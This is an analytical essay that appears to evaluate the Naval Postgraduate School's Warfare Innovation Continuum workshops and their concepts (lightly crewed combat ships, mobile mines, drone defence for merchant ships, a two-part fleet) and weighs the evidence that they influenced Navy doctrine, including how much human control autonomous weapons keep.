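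The second team wanted sailors aboard for a different reason. Its members argued that shooting down a drone has few consequences, citing Iran's attacks on American uncrewed aircraft, and that an enemy would hesitate longer before attacking a ship with people on it. Yet the team was willing to arm uncrewed vessels, and proposed sailing LMACCs alongside "equally capable" uncrewed versions. If deterrence failed, one member said, "I probably expect most of the LMACC to go away". The same member called the ships part of an expendable force. That position is hard to defend when each ship carries 15 people, and the recorded discussion doesn't resolve the problem.

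LMACC has since remained a design. *Employment of Lightly Manned Automated Combat Capability (LMACC) in EABO Operations*, another study for N9, examined how the ship could support Marines on small island bases. The work included a classified thesis and two experiments that extended the range of a 5G communications network. In an article published in 2024 or later by the Center for International Maritime Security, Gallup and DiDonato put the crew at about 25 and the price at under $200 million a ship, and called on the Navy to build a prototype.

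The larger crew is a reason to be cautious about early design estimates. The 2021 team had expected this problem and given the ship 31 beds, because earlier attempts to shrink crews had proved too optimistic. The hull has also changed. A reader of the article noticed that the ship was more than 300 feet long in a May 2024 design paper, and the design team replied that this was a first version that would almost certainly shrink. Another reader doubted that a small crew could maintain so many different weapons and still have time to train and patrol, a question that only a prototype could settle.

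### Human control and trust

The 2016 workshop on autonomy already addressed how far to trust machines. *CRUSER Hosts Annual Warfare Innovation Continuum Workshop* (Ehrlich, 2016) describes a discussion on 20 September about using autonomous weapons ethically in a war along a crowded coast. The Naval Postgraduate School filed the article under September 2016, and its timetable for that year lists Ray Buettner, CRUSER's director, as speaking on autonomy that morning. These details point to the 2016 workshop rather than one in session on the same date in 2017, which the school reported used a similar war.

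Buettner asked whether Google's self-driving cars, which have "no understanding of good, bad or evil", count as autonomous. He added that the military was moving from individual weapons toward networks of machines that share information. That makes the ethical problem harder, because if one vehicle finds a target, another identifies it and a third fires, it is less obvious which decision a person needs to control.

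In 2021 the Enders team proposed a plan for 2045 in which a network of AI systems would detect and track targets and assess the situation, but a person would always make the decision to attack. How much else the machines did would depend on the scenario, the time available, and the value of the targets, people and equipment involved. The team thought machines might take on more of the risk in wartime and have a larger role in informing ethical decisions, but said it did not yet know how to divide the work between people and machines.

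Leaving the final decision to a commander may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. As an example of useful automation, the team suggested that software could run through thousands of possible plans and offer a commander three. The commander would still choose, but the software would already have rejected nearly all the other plans. To exercise real control, commanders would need some idea of which plans were discarded and why, and enough time to ask.

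Other teams that year proposed giving machines more freedom. One of the classified teams wanted to arm submerged uncrewed vehicles and have computers near the fighting assign them to targets. The public outline does not specify whether a person would approve each shot. The JUJITSU pods, some carrying explosives, would normally wait for a remote signal, but the team suggested they might also respond to certain conditions on their own. The organisers selected both the pods and the Enders plan, so the 2021 selections do not reflect a common position on human control.

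The teams paid more attention to how sailors would come to trust the machines. LMACC's designers present the ship as a "bridge" for a Navy uneasy about arming uncrewed vessels. Crews would work alongside automation while keeping control of the weapons. Gallup and DiDonato argue that AI is not yet suitable for many kinds of warfighting without human oversight, and that building crewed ships around the technology is the best way to learn about it.

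The second LMACC team suggested having an uncrewed vessel, without weapons or radar, accompany a destroyer and carry out small maintenance tasks on itself. The Navy could try this without building a new class of warship. The first test would be only to "see how long you can survive at sea just trailing me".

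## What happens to the concepts afterwards, and whether they changed Navy thinking

A selected concept is developed further only if someone at NPS or in the Navy works on it. For years CRUSER offered the clearest route to further work because it had research funds to award. Its *Warfare Innovation Continuum (WIC) Workshop 2018* sets out the plan for the concepts from that September's workshop. CRUSER members could propose to develop them under the fiscal 2019 call for proposals. They would then present their plans at a technical conference, test the ideas in a laboratory or in the field, and give the results to the Office of Naval Research in the summer of 2020.

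Someone could work out how many concepts got that far by comparing each year's concepts of interest with CRUSER's annual reports, which summarise the research the consortium seeded. CRUSER's *Past Research Projects* lists these reports, starting with fiscal 2011. The resulting count would be a far better measure of the workshops than the number of concepts selected.

Students do much of the other follow-up work. After the 2024 workshop, they took up thesis topics that included refitting Coast Guard cutters for war, tactical formations for flotillas of uncrewed vessels, and using grey-zone activities to deter an opponent's grey-zone activities. They also designed and ran wargames. The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) lists four subjects for these, three of them classified. Teams of faculty, students and outside partners work on some concepts in short research "sprints", and NPS tries out related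 equipment at quarterly field experiments. Participants from elsewhere also carry ideas back to their own commands, which may matter a good deal but is hard to trace.

### Self-moving mines

The mining team from the 2023 workshop left the fullest public record. The team had 22 members, including officers from Brazil, Taiwan, Israel and Singapore. Its leader, Commander Erik Kowalski, had spent his career flying the Navy's mine-clearing helicopter. N9I, which had set the task, wanted new ideas about offensive mining.

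An ordinary seabed mine stays where it lands, so once an enemy clears a lane through a minefield, it stays open until someone lays more mines. The team designed mines that would move into the cleared lane themselves. They would also be easier to lay, since a ship or aircraft could drop them some distance away and let them travel to their positions.

The team spent the winter on the physical design and scenarios, and the spring on simulations, costs and feasibility. It briefed N9I in early June 2024. *Design, Engineering, and Assessment of Mobile Minefields* (Chang, Chee and colleagues, 2024), a capstone report from the same month, matches this work. In its simulations, mobile mines destroyed at least three times as many enemy ships as static ones, and the enemy took 50% longer to cross the minefield. Kowalski told Schehl that the Navy "could build self-mobile mines right now".

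These are large gains, though a mine with a motor and a navigation system would cost more than one without. The Navy would need to compare minefields of equal cost before deciding what to buy, and then test in real water whether the mines could find a cleared lane.

The workshop's contribution is also hard to judge. N9I had already picked the subject. Schehl writes that the team framed the problem during the fall quarter and then refined its ideas at the workshop, but the workshop took place in September, before that quarter began. More likely, the workshop gave the team some early concepts, and the students spent the next nine months turning one of them into a design.

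### HiDRA and the Marine Corps

At the same workshop, the amphibious team began with the hypothesis that in a war in 2040–45, landing forces would support naval campaigns by controlling key maritime terrain. The Marine Corps was already developing a similar concept. The team had to address the risk that an enemy with long-range sensors and missiles might sink a large amphibious ship before it got near the beach.

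It proposed the Highly Distributable Rapid Assault (HiDRA) family of craft, in which small transports, either very fast or hard to detect, would replace the large ship. Uncrewed underwater vehicles would carry supplies to the landing site in advance and wait on the seabed. The Marines would then arrive in craft that skim above the water at about 200 knots, and could move inland without waiting for supplies. A separate network of uncrewed vehicles would find and attack the enemy. One weakness is that anyone who discovered the supplies would know where the Marines meant to land.

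The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, which develops the Corps' future concepts, continued the research with a Navy warfare centre. NPS students ran a wargame on how amphibious forces should work with "stand-in" forces, units already deployed within range of enemy weapons, and found that no single command arrangement suited every situation. The laboratory held a tabletop exercise with liaison officers from 12 countries, and in March 2024 it ran a wargame whose results went into a model for comparing ship capabilities.

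None of these events tested HiDRA itself. They belonged to a wider Marine Corps programme that would probably have gone ahead without the workshop. Matt Van Echo, an analyst at the laboratory, called the workshop a place to "socialize ideas" and get feedback, and said it had shown the laboratory some opportunities to use uncrewed systems. His modest account is convincing, particularly as it comes from the office that was supposed to use the results.

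### Defending merchant ships in the Red Sea

Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles in November 2023. American warships shot many of the drones down, often with missiles that cost far more than their targets. The Naval Postgraduate School reported in 2025 that N96, OPNAV's surface warfare directorate, had asked it for ways to arm civilian ships against these drones.

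The resulting study is almost certainly *Design, Engineering and Assessment of Merchant and Military Sealift Command Defense*, a capstone by Da Costa Canena and Fairbrother (2025), although the details differ. They name N9I as the source of the task and assume that merchant ships would carry no weapons, because arming civilian crews raises legal and political problems. Their team instead designed a two-layer defence, in which a destroyer would detect and engage drones at long range and a small uncrewed escort beside each merchant ship would shoot at any that got through.

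The team simulated 96 combinations of threats and defences, running each 30-day simulation 50 times. It compared two radars, two long-range weapons for the destroyer and three short-range weapons for the escort. The best combination used the more powerful radar, salvos of a relatively cheap high-velocity projectile from the destroyer, and a 30 mm gun on the escort. It stopped more than 94% of attacks, even when drones attacked in swarms of five, for about half the cost of relying on the destroyer's standard missiles. If the defences had an independent 94% chance of stopping each drone, at least one drone would get through in about a quarter of five-drone attacks.

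Da Costa Canena and Fairbrother acknowledge the limits of the model. Real swarms had reportedly numbered as many as 20. The team estimated some costs from similar equipment, left out the physics of flight, and assumed that someone could control the escorts remotely and fit them with the gun. The simulation also favoured short-range weapons, because aiming errors grow with distance and the team calculated each weapon's accuracy at its normal firing range. This made the gun look better than the longer-range missile considered for the same place on the escort.

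Commander Jamie Powers, a branch head at N96, praised the school's "outside" perspective, and NPS reported that the briefing received high marks. Powers did not say that the Navy would buy the escorts. The workshop's contribution is also indirect here, because the problem came from a real conflict. All the systems engineering students on the project had attended the workshop, which may have helped them approach the task, but NPS does not trace the two-layer defence to any workshop concept.

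N9I's repeated requests are better evidence than the praise that the students' work is useful. Besides the mining and Red Sea studies, N9I assigned a 2021 capstone on logistics in a major war, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *SEA Project Archive*. The office would have little reason to keep asking if it got nothing useful from the students. But the students have to complete a capstone anyway, so asking takes N9I very little effort.

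### Kline's two-part fleet

Kline's strongest claim of influence concerns the design of the whole fleet. He told Schehl in 2024 that he had briefed the Chief of Naval Operations and other leaders on an alternative fleet at the CNO's Futures Wargame, and that the chief's staff was then examining an alternative to the force it planned to buy. The alternative fleet he briefed drew on the workshops, a campaign analysis class and a student wargame. "I don't think you can get a better mark of success than that," he said, though a ship in the Navy's budget would be stronger evidence of influence.

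The U.S. Navy's *Chief of Naval Operations Hosts Futures Game at U.S. Naval War College* (2024) confirms that Admiral Lisa Franchetti hosted the event on 16 and 17 July and wanted to "explore future force structure options". It does not mention Kline or NPS. This omission is weak evidence against his account, since a short press release would not list every briefing, but it leaves Kline as the only public source for what happened.

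Kline, in *Designing the Fleet for Future Wars*, a set of slides for an industry audience, explains the design. He would divide the fleet by task:

- **A sea-denial force** would operate far forward and try to stop the enemy from using an area of sea. It would consist of many small vessels, uncrewed where possible, along with missiles, mines and aircraft. Each local group would be able to fight without outside communications.
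- **A sea-control force** would keep the Navy's traditional ships, including carriers. It would protect shipping and ports, and attack targets ashore when conditions allowed.

Submarines and other undersea systems would support both forces.

The case for large numbers rests on a simple model of missile combat. If two sides have identical ships but one has *k* times as many, its combat power is *k*² times as great, because it fires more missiles and gives the enemy more targets. A side outnumbered two to one faces four times its own combat power, and would have to cut the enemy's targeting effectiveness to a quarter of normal to compensate. Kline concludes that the Navy should count weapons instead of ships and put many of them on cheap vessels. But the formula assumes identical ships, so it does not show how many small craft are worth one destroyer.

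His example for the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, includes six LMACCs, 70 uncrewed surface vessels, four large uncrewed submarines, 200 mines and ten uncrewed aircraft, with Marine missile batteries on land. The LMACCs would carry 48 long-range anti-ship missiles in total. He would also change the sea-control force, making 64 of the 88 aircraft in its carrier air wing uncrewed. He wants to develop the local forces with countries near important straits, which makes political sense but gives those governments a say in whether the force can operate.

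The idea predates the workshops. Kline traces it to Wayne Hughes's 2007 proposal for a two-part fleet, and Kline himself proposed separate forces for sea denial and sea control in 2017. The 2021–22 continuum gave students and engineers a chance to work out the details. Watkins notes that Kline also served on the CNO's advisory panel on fleet design. Navy leaders could therefore have heard the argument from him even without the workshops. His slides include a warning that analysts are either "unbiased and ignorant or biased and informed", and he puts himself in the second group.

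### The 2026 "hedge fleet"

In February 2026, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, issued *Fighting Instructions*, which introduced a "Hedge Strategy" (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Chief of Naval Operations Unveils “Fighting Instructions” at U.S. Naval War College*, 2026). The strategy would use uncrewed systems and other fast-changing technology to complement the Navy's main forces (U.S. Naval War College, *Chief of Naval Operations Announces Navy’s “Fighting Instructions” During Address*, 2026).

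*The Navy-After-Next* (Galdorisi, 2026) compares the resulting "hedge fleet" with three competing designs for the future Navy. The hedge fleet would place robotic systems and crewed ships forward in groups tailored to a region, with equipment including mines and cheap uncrewed vessels. This is close to Kline's sea-denial force, but Kline would reorganise the entire fleet around two tasks, while Caudle's hedge would supplement the existing fleet.

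Galdorisi does not mention NPS. The resemblance alone is weak evidence of NPS influence, because anyone comparing the prices of a $2.2 billion destroyer and a small uncrewed boat might reach a similar conclusion. A citation to NPS work in the *Fighting Instructions*, or in the staff papers behind them, would be much stronger evidence. Galdorisi does say that Congress has been reluctant to fund large numbers of uncrewed vessels until the Navy produces a concept of operations for them. This gives the school an opening, because Kline has already sketched such a concept for sea denial.

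### Which came first?

Watkins reported in May 2026 that the continuum had shown "measurable impact on Navy thinking and doctrine". Watkins gave no measurements, but cited Kline's statement that distributed maritime operations and contested logistics (supply under attack) "later emerged as formal Navy operating concepts". The dates support part of Kline's statement.

| Date | At NPS | Elsewhere in the Navy |
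|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Capstones propose spreading combat power among many small ships and uncrewed aircraft | – |
| September 2013 | Workshop on distributing air and surface forces | – |
| May 2014 | Students brief a distributed surface force | – |
| 2015 | – | Surface-force admirals sponsor workshops on distributed lethality |
| May 2017 | – | Navy Warfare Development Command is writing a concept for distributed maritime operations |
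| September 2017 | Workshop on distributed maritime operations | – |
| 2018 | Capstone on distributed maritime operations | The Navy presents the concept for wide discussion |
| September 2019 | Workshop on contested logistics | – |
| 2020 | Capstone on contested logistics | – |
| 2022 | – | The Navy calls distributed maritime operations its "foundational operating concept" |

Kline's best case is the 2013 workshop. *Distributed Surface Forces Final Presentation SEA-20A* (Buss, 2014) records a student briefing on a distributed surface force in May 2014. In 2015 the Navy was still defining distributed lethality, the idea of giving more surface ships offensive weapons and spreading them out. The U.S. Naval War College's *'Distributed Lethality' concept gains focus at NWC* describes the third workshop in a series that two surface-warfare admirals sponsored that year. ExecutiveGov reported that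 the task force behind the concept was preparing for a formal wargame in 2016. NPS was therefore working on distributed forces before the distributed lethality workshops, but the 2001 capstone shows that its interest also long predated the continuum.

The 2017 workshop is weaker evidence. The U.S. Navy's *Advanced Warfighting Summit Focus On Enabling Distributed Maneuver* (2017) shows that by 19 May the Navy Warfare Development Command had already been assigned to write the Distributed Maritime Operations concept. NPS held a workshop named after the concept four months later, and Englehorn's report, *Warfare Innovation Continuum (WIC) Workshop Distributed Maritime Operations (DMO)* (2017), came out in December. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy first presented the idea for broad consideration in 2018. Kline is right that the workshop preceded the formal concept, but NPS was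 exploring an idea the Navy had already named and assigned.

The idea also had other sources. CIMSEC's *Distributed Maritime Operations Topic Week* traces part of the background to Admiral Richardson's 2016 *Design* and the surface force's January 2017 response. Richardson argued that the Navy could not buy its way out of its problems and needed new thinking, though he did not use the term "distributed maritime operations".

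Watkins names no Navy document and gives no date for contested logistics, so readers can't tell from that account whether the NPS work came first. NPS worked on the subject in 2019 and 2020, and by 2024 the Navy was treating supply in contested areas as part of distributed maritime operations. NPS may have influenced the Navy, or both may have been responding to the same Chinese missiles.

Ideas also travelled from the Navy to NPS. Kline published a tactical doctrine for distributed lethality in 2016, after the surface force had taken up the concept. In the Naval Postgraduate School's *2017 Fleet Design Wargame* (2019), players explored how to design a fleet that could win control of the sea while an enemy tried to invade an ally's island. *Combined, Joint and Coalition Warfare at Sea* describes another game, for US Fleet Forces Command, that would use lessons from the first one and from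 NPS classes to examine "emerging Fleet concepts".

Ideas could also plausibly have passed from the workshops to the Navy. Englehorn reports that the Navy Warfare Development Command, an early co-sponsor, also received information and ideas from later workshops. The command then wrote the distributed operations concept. A draft citing a workshop report, or an account from one of the drafters, could show whether any of those ideas made it into the concept.

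### What independent sources add

There is little independent evidence on whether the workshops changed Navy thinking. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) suggests that members of Congress ask which analyses led the Navy to adopt distributed maritime operations, and how far exercises have confirmed those analyses. It does not mention NPS. It also quotes a critic who thinks people across the Navy interpret the concept in too many different ways. A concept open to so many interpretations is easy for several institutions to claim as their own. The trade publication Inside Defense obtained the 2020 workshop report and described its scenario, but did not report any effect on policy.

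In *Navy Force Structure Review Strategic Risk Workshop and Technology Review*, NPS researchers set out to compare the Navy's planned fleet with an alternative for 2040. They expected the review to inform the next assessment of the fleet's size and the fiscal 2024 shipbuilding plan. The study's summary does not connect it to the WIC workshops, but anyone looking for the school's influence can check those two documents, while most claims made for the workshops are harder to test.

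The workshops have probably helped NPS choose research subjects and win the attention of Navy staff, but there is no good public evidence that they caused the Navy to adopt a major concept. Some influence may be hidden in classified work, and staff officers rarely cite conversations, so a lack of citations does not prove that the workshops had no influence.

### Officers as the main product

The organisers see their main product as officers who think differently, and none of this counts against that view. A list of adopted concepts would not show that an officer rejected a bad plan ten years later because of something learned at a workshop.

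But that view needs evidence beyond testimonials. NPS could set a planning problem before the workshop and a similar one a year later, both for students who attend and for classmates who don't, and have reviewers score the answers without knowing who had attended. The comparison is needed because a year of graduate study should improve anyone's planning. Volunteers may also be more inventive to begin with, so if a workshop had more applicants than places, NPS could fill some places by lottery.

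Lasting effects would take longer to measure. NPS could contact both groups after three and five years, ask for examples of decisions they had handled differently, and check those examples with their commanders. It could also ask which people from the workshop they had worked with since. Kline told Watkins that his standard is whether the school's work "makes the fleet better prepared to fight and win", and officers back at sea are best placed to show that.
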